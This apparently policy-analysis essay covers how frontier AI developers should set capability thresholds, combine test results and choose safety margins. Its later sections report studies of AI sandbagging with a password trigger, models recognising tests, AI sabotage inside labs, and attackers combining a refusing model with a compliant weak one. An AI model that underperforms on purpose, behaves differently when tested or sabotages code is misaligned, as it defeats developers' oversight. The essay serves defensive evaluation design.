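When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more strongly. The formula becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p approaches minus infinity. Fourati applied these averages to GPT-5's published scores in ten areas of cognition. The model scored 58 percent by the ordinary average and 16 percent by the geometric mean, mostly because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. The geometric mean would have been zero if Fourati had not replaced zeros with a tiny positive number.

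*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a similar sliding scale to jobs. At one end, strong abilities compensate for weak ones, and at the other, the weakest required ability limits performance. For example, someone with excellent spatial reasoning can't drive without learning the movements involved.

But replacing the average with a stricter overall score doesn't solve the problem for safety triggers. Suppose there are two models, Alder and Birch, and the level of concern for each ability is 70.

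| | Expert biology | Autonomy | Stealth | Average | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 95 | 40 | 30 | 55 | Could supply the step that human attackers lack |
| Birch | 15 | 75 | 75 | 55 | Has two of the conditions for causing harm alone |

A trigger set at an average of 70 would miss both Alder and Birch. A trigger set at 55 would catch both, but it would also catch a third model, Cedar, which scores 55 on everything and poses neither hazard. The geometric mean performs worse, at about 48 for Alder, 44 for Birch and 55 for Cedar, so the harmless model ranks highest. Measures that penalise uneven ability are useful for judging whether a system is generally intelligent, but they can give a low score to a specialist that is dangerous because its ability is uneven.

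The fault trees show which scores to use instead. Where a path to harm requires a model to supply several abilities together, the relevant score is the lowest of them. For autonomy and stealth, that is 30 for Alder and 75 for Birch. Where any one ability would complete a different path to harm, each ability needs its own threshold and crossing one is enough, so Alder's weak stealth does not offset its biology score.

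### The case for single-skill triggers

A developer can test its model, but it doesn't know who has a laboratory, money or a grudge. A single-skill trigger avoids this problem by assuming that someone has everything else needed to cause harm. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue in a similar spirit for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce. But for some harms, hardly anyone may have everything else they need, and a developer that never checks will treat those harms as imminent.

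Single-skill thresholds are also clearer. Anterola and colleagues argue that developers' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company with weak triggers can claim to be as safe as its competitors and pressure them to match it. They propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. A threshold for one skill is easier to standardise than one for four, because everyone has to agree on only one definition and one set of tests.

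Single-skill thresholds are often less clear in practice than they look. Jackson and colleagues note that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. Testing can add to the uncertainty, because a benchmark for one skill may also reflect several others. For example, a model could do well on difficult biology questions partly because it reasons well in general.

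Some medical exams include "killer stations", which a student must pass whatever the total mark. Homer and Russell consider these hard to defend because a result from one station is unreliable. That is a reason for AI developers to measure a decisive skill with several tests, but not a reason to let other skills compensate for it.

Single-skill triggers are also harder for developers to avoid. A developer with a profitable model has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed a threshold, and every extra condition gives it another way to reach that conclusion. If safeguards are required only when a model has hacking skill, autonomy and stealth, the developer can avoid them by concluding that the model lacks any one of the three. The dispute over OpenAI's mention of long-range autonomy was about such a condition. With a single-skill trigger, the developer can still dispute how skilled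 the model is, but outsiders know which test results to ask for.

### The case against

The most practical objection is that a trigger based on dual-use knowledge burdens both those who would use it to make a weapon and those who would use it to develop vaccines. Even modest abilities are dual-use. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, give the example of a model whose only ability is explaining information well, which could help an attacker understand complex material or a programmer fix bugs. They recommend weighing a capability's benefits against its risks.

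Dual use matters more for deciding where to set a threshold and which safeguards to require than for deciding how many skills should trigger them. Crossing a threshold normally calls for protections rather than a ban, and a developer can set the level high enough that most legitimate work falls below it. A combination of skills may also be just as useful as a single one, since autonomy and planning are among the abilities customers most want.

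Another objection is that single-skill triggers exaggerate the danger. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes a crude method called the parts count, which assumes that the failure of any component makes the whole system fail. In its example, two amplifiers back each other up, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so the parts count puts the chance of system failure at 2 in 1,000. Most of these failures are harmless because the other amplifier keeps working. Counting only the failures that would disable the system by themselves lowers the figure to 2 in 10,000. A policy that treats every worrying skill as sufficient for catastrophe could overstate the risk by a similar factor.

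But analysts using the same handbook still classify a failure as critical when they don't know its effects. They relax this assumption only for failures they have studied and found harmless. The equivalent for AI would be to keep a single-skill trigger until someone has shown which other conditions the harm requires and that those conditions are absent.

Single-skill triggers can also understate the danger. Jackson and colleagues warn that testing capabilities in isolation misses their interactions, which can lead assessors to underestimate risk as well as overestimate it. Two moderate abilities may be dangerous together even if neither reaches its own threshold. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* observes that great competence in one area and incompetence in another can also combine to create new paths to harm. For example, an agent might be skilled enough to alter a company's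 live systems but poor at recognising that they are live, and a test of its technical skill would miss that weakness.

A threshold on a single skill can cover a combination of skills that the developer already knows about. If a harm requires both autonomy and stealth, a threshold on autonomy alone will apply to every model capable of that harm, provided the developer sets it no higher than the level of autonomy the harm requires. The drawback is that it will also apply to autonomous models without stealth. Neither single-skill thresholds nor thresholds on combinations help with combinations that nobody has identified, which only broader testing could find.

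### Combining models that are safe on their own

Both kinds of threshold usually apply to one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. A capable model may refuse malicious requests, while a weaker one may comply but lack the ability to carry them out. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker who uses the capable model for difficult work that looks harmless, and the weaker model for the rest, can get results that neither would provide alone.

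In one experiment, the attacker wanted working code with a deliberate security flaw. The mismatched pair of models with the largest improvement succeeded in 43 percent of cases, compared with about 3 percent or less for either model alone. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers used the stronger model in that pair to generate the programming problems and a different AI model to judge the answers, but judging errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The success rate tended to rise when either model in a pair was more capable.

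Newer models show the same effect. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested attackers on 50 hazardous biology questions. The attackers answered correctly about 1 percent of the time when they asked GPT-5 directly and about 50 percent when they combined it with a weak model. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were guesses. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that well-protected frontier models can also make openly available models more dangerous.

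These results are stronger evidence against conjunctive thresholds than against single-skill ones. In the fault tree, the attacker satisfies an AND gate with pieces from different suppliers. A model that supplies only some of the pieces won't trigger a conjunctive threshold that requires all of them in one model. The capable model can still trigger a single-skill threshold, because it has the skill even if it refuses to use it for harm.

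The resulting safeguards must then handle requests that look innocent individually. Brown and colleagues found promise in defences that track a user's requests over time, although these would be weaker against people who spread their requests across several accounts. Jones and colleagues also recommend that developers keep reassessing a model for as long as it is in use, because every new release by another company creates new combinations of models. A finding that a model falls below a threshold can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

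## How does the combining rule change false alarms and misses?

A developer has to judge its model's abilities from test results, some of which are wrong. The comparison of triggers so far has ignored these errors, but their effect depends on the rule for combining the results. If one alert is enough to require safeguards, the developer will miss few hazardous models but apply unnecessary safeguards to many harmless ones. Requiring every test to raise an alert reduces these false alarms but lets more hazardous models through.

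### Three tests for one hazard

A test's sensitivity is the share of hazardous models it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless models it clears. A test with 90 percent sensitivity misses 10 percent of hazardous models (false negatives), and one with 90 percent specificity raises a false alarm for 10 percent of harmless models (false positives). Moving the alert score reduces one error only by increasing the other. If Larkspur's developer had set its alert at 40 percent instead of 50, it would have flagged more hazardous models but also more harmless ones. Combining several tests can reduce both errors, but only under some rules.

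Suppose a developer has three tests for the same hazard, each 90 percent sensitive and 90 percent specific. Their errors are independent, so a mistake on one test makes a mistake on another no more likely. The developer could use any of these rules:

- **Any one alert is enough.** A hazardous model gets through only if all three tests miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the time, so the rule catches 99.9 percent. A harmless model stays clear only if all three tests clear it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 percent of the time. The other 27.1 percent are false alarms.
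- **Two of the three must agree.** The chance that all three tests flag a hazardous model is 72.9 percent, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 24.3 percent, so the rule catches 97.2 percent. The same calculation for harmless models gives 2.8 percent false alarms.
- **All three must agree.** The rule catches 72.9 percent of hazardous models and has false alarms for 0.1 percent of harmless ones.

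A "two of three" rule produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single test. An "any one" rule nearly eliminates misses but almost triples false alarms, and an "all three" rule does the reverse.

### What each error costs

To choose between the rules, the developer needs to know how common hazardous models are and how bad each error is. Suppose a fifth of models are hazardous, needless safeguards on a harmless model cost 1 unit, and a miss costs R units. Safeguards on a hazardous model don't count as a cost here, because they are money well spent. The average cost per model is then:

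Expected cost = 0.8 × false-alarm rate + 0.2 × miss rate × R

| Rule | Hazardous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Cost if R = 50 | Cost if R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 90% | 10% | 1.08 | 0.18 |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% | 2.71 | 0.27 |

When a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm (R = 50), "any one" is the best rule. When it is only 5 times as bad, "two of three" is best by a wide margin, and both of the other rules do worse than a single test. Extra tests can therefore leave a developer worse off if it combines them badly. "Any one" and "two of three" are equally good when R is 36. "All three" is best only if R is below about 0.44, which would mean that missing a hazardous model was less serious than applying safeguards to a harmless one.

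R already includes the chance that a miss leads to disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost $500 billion and needless safeguards cost $1 billion. R would be 50 if one in ten missed models led to a disaster, and 5 if one in a hundred did. So two people who agree about the tests and the value of a life may still prefer different rules because they disagree about how many capable attackers there are.

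They may also bear different losses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which discusses when an AI company should face an outside audit, notes that some stakeholders will more readily tolerate needlessly heavy audits, while others will more readily tolerate dangerous systems escaping scrutiny. A developer bears most of the losses from its false alarms, through delays and lost customers, while the public suffers most of the harm from a miss. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore use too low a value of R and require too much agreement between tests.

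### When to act on a probability

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single model. Let p be the probability that it is hazardous, given all the evidence. Adding safeguards has an expected cost of 1 − p, because they are wasted if the model is harmless. Leaving them out has an expected cost of p × R. Safeguards are the better choice when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which means:

p > 1 / (1 + R)

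The cut-off is about 2 percent for R = 50 and about 17 percent for R = 5. The 1-in-101 figure for a false negative 100 times as harmful as a false positive came from this formula.

The formula also shows why the two best rules perform equally well at R = 36. If a fifth of models are hazardous, the odds before testing are 1 to 4. Each alert multiplies the odds by 9, because hazardous models trigger alerts nine times as often as harmless ones, and each clear result divides them by 9. After one alert and two clear results, the odds are 1 to 36, or a probability of 1 in 37, which is exactly the cut-off when R is 36. After two alerts and one clear result, the probability is 69 percent, which justifies safeguards at almost any plausible R.

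These figures depend on the share of models that are hazardous, which nobody knows. If it were one in fifty, the odds that a model with one alert out of three is hazardous would be only 1 to 441, and "any one" would be the better rule only if R were above 441. As models become more capable, that share rises, and a developer has more reason to act on a single alert.

### Voting in industrial safety systems

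Engineers face the same choice when they design automatic shutdown systems for refineries and chemical plants. Sensors monitor pressure or another condition, and the system stops the process if the reading becomes dangerous. A failure to stop when there is danger is a miss, and an unnecessary shutdown, which engineers call a spurious trip, is a false alarm. *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, lists the common arrangements and explains that the choice depends on the required level of safety and on the frequency and cost of spurious trips.

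The table compares the arrangements, assuming that each sensor has a 1 percent chance of missing a real danger and a 1 percent chance of reporting one when there is none, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

| Sensors that must agree | Fails to stop in danger | Stops without danger |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

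"Two of two" is cheap and rarely interrupts production with a spurious trip, but it fails to act twice as often as a single device, according to Kenexis' *Comparison of voting arrangements in SIS*. "Two of three" fails to act less often than a single sensor and causes fewer spurious trips. However, it is no better than "one of two" at avoiding failures or "two of two" at avoiding spurious trips, according to the refining trade magazine PTQ (2024). Because no arrangement is best at everything, Torres Echeverria, in a thesis on the design of these systems, optimises them jointly for the probability of failure when needed, the rate of spurious trips and lifetime cost.

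AI developers can use plant engineers' reasoning about combining rules, but not their failure rates. Engineers can test a pressure sensor against a known pressure and collect failure records for the same device over many years. Nobody has a large collection of AI models already known to be hazardous or harmless, so the sensitivity of a weapons or hacking test is mostly guesswork. A developer may know that an "any one" rule misses fewer hazardous models than a "two of three" rule without knowing whether either is good enough.

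### Tests that share a flaw

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent, but tests of AI models often share a cause of error, such as the prompts, a limit on computing power or an overcautious model that refuses to answer.

Suppose the three tests behave independently half the time and otherwise all give the same result, right or wrong. "Any one" now misses about 5 percent of hazardous models, and "all three" falsely flags about 5 percent of harmless ones. Both rates were 0.1 percent when the tests were fully independent. "Two of three" makes each kind of error 6.4 percent of the time, up from 2.8 percent. If the tests always gave the same result, all three rules would perform like a single test, and the other two tests would add no information.

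Correlation also reduces the drawbacks of the extreme rules. The false alarm rate for "any one" falls from 27.1 to about 19 percent because the false alarms increasingly affect the same models. In this example, the two best rules still cross at R = 36, so shared flaws don't change which rule is better, but they do make all the rules less reliable than they appear.

Industry guards against shared failures by using diverse sensors. PTQ describes building redundancy into a set of sensors either by buying devices with the same technology from different manufacturers or by using different technologies. Using different technologies is likely to prevent more shared failures, since sensors that work in the same way can fail in the same way. Similarly, an AI developer could combine a question test, a trial with human volunteers and an assessment by outsiders with their own methods, which would provide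 much more protection than three question tests written by one team.

### Several hazards at once

A policy with several single-skill thresholds also applies an "any one" rule, but to different hazards. Suppose it has five categories, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless model sets off at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. To bring the overall rate back to 5 percent, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent in each category. With the same tests, it would have to raise the alert scores, which would cause more misses.

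This is a real drawback of adding categories, but 23 percent probably exaggerates it. A model that is good at everything may set off several alarms at once, so the alarms would affect fewer models. A false alarm in one category also needn't trigger every safeguard, since OpenAI's requirements, for example, differ between categories.

### Good tests with the wrong rule

A trigger that doesn't match the hazard causes false alarms or misses even when the tests are perfect. Suppose error-free tests show that 30 of 100 models have dangerous hacking skill, 30 have long-range autonomy and 15 have both.

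| Trigger | If hacking skill alone is enough for severe harm | If severe harm needs both skills |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill alone | No errors | 15 false alarms |
| Both skills together | 15 misses, half of all hazardous models | No errors |

These errors come from the combining rule, so better tests would not remove them. Only a better account of how the harm happens could do that, and fault trees are meant to provide one. Testing errors and combining-rule errors are easy to confuse because both can leave a harmless model under safeguards or a hazardous one without them. As a result, a developer may respond to a miss by buying more tests when it needed to change the trigger.

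Test error can make a conjunctive threshold miss hazardous models even when severe harm really does require both skills. If each test is 90 percent sensitive and their errors are independent, both tests flag only 81 percent of the hazardous models. To catch 90 percent, each test would need a sensitivity of about 95 percent. A developer that adopts a conjunctive threshold should therefore lower the alert score for each skill, or treat an unclear result on either one as an alert. Otherwise it will miss more hazardous models than it would with a threshold on one skill, even though the conjunctive threshold describes the danger more accurately.

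### Where test errors come from

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most AI evaluations are biased towards underestimating the worst case. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives one reason for this. Large benchmarks measure average performance, but finding the limit of a model's ability requires testing it with ample resources and help with incidental obstacles. Attackers care about that limit too, since they can discard failed attempts and use one that succeeds.

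**Weak elicitation.** A test can underestimate a model because the testers didn't draw out its best performance. One cause is a limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured the longest hacking tasks that models could complete at least 80 percent of the time, with length defined as the hours a skilled person would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the result for the best models was roughly 2 hours. With 50 million, it was 14 hours. If a developer had set its threshold at 8 hours, the same model would have fallen below or above it depending on the testers' token limit.

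*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On the five benchmarks in the main experiment, it used compute budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. Newer models generally made better use of the extra compute, so a test with a fixed budget may become less sensitive with each generation of models.

The effect of extra tokens varies between subjects. In the hacking tasks, models could see from the software whether an attempt had succeeded, as real attackers usually can. On medical questions, extra tokens made little difference. AISI suggests that gains may also be smaller where feedback is slow or unclear, as it often is in laboratory work. The sevenfold increase in hacking may therefore not apply to biology.

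Google acknowledges in its framework that other people may put far more effort into eliciting a dangerous ability than Google puts into testing for it, so it needs to be cautious in its tests. It doesn't expect this for automated AI research, because no outsider is likely to work harder at that than Google itself. For that hazard, Google can treat its own research progress as evidence.

A model might also sandbag, deliberately underperforming to hide an ability from its testers. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether experts could detect this. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying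 prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three decoys, so its sensitivity was 50 percent and its specificity was zero. In another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. These percentages are far too uncertain to use as general error rates because they come from five models and one blue team. The red team had also deliberately trained the models to sandbag, which may make the behaviour harder to notice than sandbagging that arises by accident.

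More encouragingly for thresholds, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to the test restored its full performance every time. The harmless models sometimes improved as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer applying a capability threshold doesn't need to know why the earlier score was low. It can train every model this way and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with password-based sandbagging may respond to this training more easily than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

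**Recognising a test.** Sandbagging is more dangerous if a model can tell when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of real conversations and of tests, and asked which was which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored highest.

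A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they remarked that they were being tested. Li and colleagues note that a model that recognises a test might score too low by underperforming on purpose, or too high by exploiting its knowledge of the test. The evidence so far justifies wider margins more than discarding test results.

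**Saturated benchmarks.** A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 widely used benchmarks and, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found high or very high saturation in 29. Tests in safety policies have the same problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of the autonomy tests in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report were already saturated. In August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

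Saturation mainly produces false alarms, at least under a precautionary rule. If every new model gets nearly full marks, the test flags them all, so its sensitivity is 100 percent and its specificity is zero. The developer then has to add safeguards to every model or find other evidence that some are harmless. Misses return if the developer stops counting the test or replaces it with weaker evidence.

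*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looks for that other evidence in the way models solve easy problems. The researchers had an AI judge compare pairs of models using only their correct solutions, then used the comparisons to predict how well each model would do on harder problems. The average squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of that of predictions from benchmark scores alone. But judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. The method may therefore fail when a new kind of model advances suddenly, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

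Question format can also inflate scores. Bengio and colleagues point out that many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which models can sometimes answer through shortcuts. A model that picks the right laboratory procedure from four options may be unable to write it out. Developers can reduce this kind of false alarm fairly easily by using open-ended questions. Misses are harder to rule out, because a developer can't easily prove that it has found the limit of what a model can do.

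Most of these flaws affect several tests at once. A low token budget, a sandbagging model or a policy of refusing dangerous requests would lower the scores on all three tests in the worked example. This shared error makes the "any one" rule much less protective. A developer would often do better to improve elicitation on the first three tests before adding a fourth.

### How far below the threshold to set the alert

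A developer can also reduce misses by widening the safety margin to cover both test error and the model's progress between tests. If a skill becomes dangerous at 80 points, rises by 2 points a month and is tested every four months, it can gain 8 points between tests, so the alert would be set at 72 before allowing for test error.

Now suppose the test has a standard error of 3 points, which is the typical size of the random error in a score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a score falls more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value only 5 percent of the time. The developer therefore adds 1.645 × 3, or about 5 points:

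Margin = progress between tests + allowance for error = (2 × 4) + (1.645 × 3) ≈ 13 points

The alert should be set at about 67, so that a model on course to reach 80 before the next test has only about a 5 percent chance of not triggering it. This setting also causes more false alarms. A model with a true score of 67 triggers the alert half the time, although it would reach only 75 by the next test.

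More frequent testing is the best way to narrow this margin. Monthly testing reduces it to about 7 points, because the model gains only 2 points between tests. Averaging four independent runs of each test halves the standard error but reduces the margin only to about 10.5 points.

The rate of progress is uncertain. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months, about twice as fast as it had estimated the previous November. At that rate, task length grows 80 percent in four months. If 16-hour tasks marked the dangerous level, the alert would have to be set at about 9 hours to allow for four months of progress, before any allowance for test error. A developer still using the November estimate would have set it at 11 or 12 hours.

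The formula covers only random error and steady progress, so it does not protect against a test that consistently gives low scores. Better elicitation raised Larkspur's score by 19 points, from 38 to 57 percent, which is more than the whole margin calculated here. A developer that suspects such a bias should correct it or add a separate allowance for it.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, approach the problem from the other side and ask how long a crossing might go unnoticed. In their model, each test can detect a certain level of danger, and the developer's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. In the simplest case, where the tests are equally good at every level, the chance of having noticed a crossing is:

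P(noticed) = 1 − e^(−k × d)

Here d is how far the model has gone past the threshold, and k measures how good the tests are. If k is 0.2 per point, the chance that the developer has noticed is 63 percent when the model is 5 points past the threshold and reaches 95 percent at 15 points. At 2 points a month, getting to 15 points would mean seven and a half months of unprotected use. An alert set 15 points below the dangerous level would have a 95 percent chance of going off before the model became dangerous.

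Bova and colleagues assume that a test never detects a danger that isn't there, so the "any one" rule has no drawback and an extra test can only help. Their model is therefore good for estimating delays but can't be used to decide how many tests must agree, because that choice depends on false alarms.

### Why a cheap first response can come early

Every calculation so far has treated safeguards as all or nothing. If a developer can begin with something cheaper, it can act on much weaker evidence. Suppose a response costs c if the model turns out to be harmless and prevents a loss of b if it is hazardous. The response is worthwhile when:

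p > c / (c + b)

With R = 50 again, full safeguards cost 1 and prevent a loss of 50, so they are worthwhile above a probability of about 2 percent. A first response, such as limiting access to trusted customers and moving the weights to more secure storage, might cost 0.05 and prevent half the loss, which would make it worthwhile above 0.2 percent. Once it is in place, full safeguards can prevent only the other half of the loss, so the probability that justifies them rises to about 3.7 percent. A graded policy can therefore begin earlier and still impose full safeguards on fewer harmless models.

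In the three-test example, the developer could use the first response after one alert and full safeguards after two. The expected cost is then about 0.18, compared with 0.23 for "any one" and 0.30 for "two of three". Grading the response keeps most of the protection of "any one" while avoiding most of its burden. But if the first response prevents less than a third of the loss, the developer would do better to apply full safeguards after any one alert.

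Medical screening uses the same idea. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test is 90 percent sensitive and 90 percent specific. It flags 9 of the 10 patients but also 99 healthy people, so treating everyone it flags would be a bad policy. Screening costs less than treatment and can use a lower bar, so doctors follow up with a more careful test before treating anyone. Even if the second test is only as accurate as the first, with independent errors, it leaves about 8 patients and 10 healthy people.

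The follow-up also causes misses. Treating only people who test positive twice is an "all must agree" rule, and here it misses 2 of the 10 patients. A screening programme can invite those people again in a year or two, but a company that has published a model's weights can't take them back. Because of this problem, Larkspur's developer treated an unresolved follow-up study as a threshold crossing, so only clear evidence of safety could cancel the alert.

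Industrial plants also grade their responses. An alarm usually sounds before the automatic shutdown so that an operator can correct the problem without stopping production. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for AI policy. Training compute is easy to measure early, so it can serve as an initial filter for closer scrutiny and precautionary measures. Capability thresholds can then determine whether stronger safeguards are necessary. Google similarly sets lighter, proportionate mitigations for its tracked capability levels, which sit below the levels that trigger a heavier response.

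A graded policy can go wrong in two ways. If the first alert goes off at a probability of 0.2 percent, up to 499 of every 500 alerts at that level will be false, and staff may learn to ignore them, much as nurses do with monitors that beep all day. An automatic first response is less vulnerable to this than one that depends on someone's attention. The developer may also choose a first response that prevents nothing. Further testing, for example, reduces harm only if the developer holds back the release, or at least limits access, until it has the results.

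## Should autonomous software engineering trigger controls on its own?

Developers have often used autonomous software engineering, the ability to write, test and repair programs with little human direction, as an early trigger. It works well for deciding when to start light precautions and closer testing, because models have so far become good at it before they became dangerous in other ways. It is a poor basis for full safeguards, because models with nearly the same coding scores can differ greatly in the harm they make possible. Developers have therefore moved towards thresholds based on how much AI speeds up research, but these may trigger safeguards too late.

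### Three hazards behind one skill

Coding skill is a proxy for three hazards: cyberattacks, faster AI research, and sabotage inside the company that built the model. Each hazard also depends on something a coding test doesn't measure.

Software engineering and cyberattacks require many of the same skills. A model that can trace a crash in an unfamiliar program has much of the skill it needs to find a security flaw there. But attacking a whole network also requires planning and avoiding detection, and better coding doesn't necessarily improve either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers the company's best coding agent at its release in February 2026. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved 53 percent of challenges about getting past defences, compared with 52 and 53 percent for two earlier models. It solved none of the problems in CyScenarioBench, which tests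 planning multi-stage attacks.

Faster AI research is a concern because it could bring every other danger forward. Anthropic gives this as a reason for watching AI research in particular, and adds that the field suits AI's current strengths and is easier to assess than others. Much of the work is coding, but the rest limits how much a good coding model can help. Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and half on choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace, an example of Amdahl's law. For a fivefold speed-up, coding would have to take at least 80 percent of the time, or AI would have to improve the other work as well.

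Sabotage is a risk because coding agents inside an AI company can often change the code that trains or monitors later models. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it explained that the main danger behind its lower research threshold was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, not theft of the weights. Coding skill gives a model the means to commit sabotage, but motive and the ability to escape notice are separate conditions in the fault tree for a model that acts alone.

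Two successive OpenAI models show how much these hazards can change while a coding score stays nearly the same. GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on Monorepo-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce real changes to OpenAI's own code. But GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. It also averaged 0.88 out of 1 on a set of sabotage tasks, up from 0.66 and higher than human machine-learning specialists scored. The sabotage scores are evidence only of technical ability, because Apollo Research, which ran the tasks, had instructed the model to compromise another model, and the tasks were short and did not test whether it could conceal what it had done.

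By September 2026 the levels of the two hazards had diverged further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity but below even High in self-improvement. If coding skill had been the only trigger, OpenAI would have had to respond to both hazards in the same way.

### The early coding triggers

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had a model autonomy category whose middle levels relied heavily on coding. A model reached Medium if it could complete well-specified coding tasks on a small or artificial project, or carry out a varied series of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server. It reached High if it could do new, open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase and that work would be a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a code change that trains a new model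 to be better at editing code.

The Critical level required more than ordinary engineering. The model had to be able to survive and copy itself with minimal instruction, steal its own weights, or do AI research with full autonomy. Finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency would count as such research.

A high enough autonomy rating triggered obligations regardless of the model's other scores. OpenAI reasoned that abilities may improve at different rates, so it was safer to act when any one category rose than to wait for all of them. OpenAI could not release a model that still rated High after safeguards, and it could not continue developing one that still rated Critical.

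When OpenAI split up the category in 2025, it kept self-improvement, the part closest to software engineering, as a trigger. It reasoned that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse, and that self-improvement requires different tests from long-range autonomy or replication. However, reaching the High level for self-improvement no longer bars a model's release.

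Anthropic weakened its equivalent sooner. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt autonomously. In October 2024 it turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", because it no longer believed the abilities it had first specified justified those safeguards.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy define the checkpoint as the ability to do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" autonomously. By the time a model reached it, the company would aim to have its next level of security in place or nearly so. It would also publish an update and start testing for two higher thresholds:

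- AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. This required stronger security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level.
- AI R&D-5, the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and the efficiency with which developers use it. This required at least enough security to stop theft by states, as well as a similar written case.

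Anthropic considered a model's failure on the software tasks sufficient to rule out both research thresholds, but if a model passed, the company had to look further. This is sound for AI R&D-4, because a model can hardly replace a researcher if it cannot do an afternoon's programming. It is weaker for AI R&D-5, because a model that failed the checkpoint could still cause the acceleration described in that threshold by proposing much better training methods while human engineers, or another model, wrote the code.

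Anthropic's current policy omits the checkpoint and both numbered thresholds. But the company says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, which would restore something like the checkpoint.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose the simplest trigger in its 2024 *AGI Readiness Policy*. Once its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming problems, it would have to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before releasing them or developing them much further. Outsiders can easily check a clear threshold on a public test, but it quickly becomes outdated. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported about 66 percent for its R1 model, whose weights anyone could download. Magic could still use its threshold to decide when to begin testing,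 but a score above 50 percent no longer distinguished an unusually dangerous model from an ordinary good one.

### From testing a skill to measuring an effect

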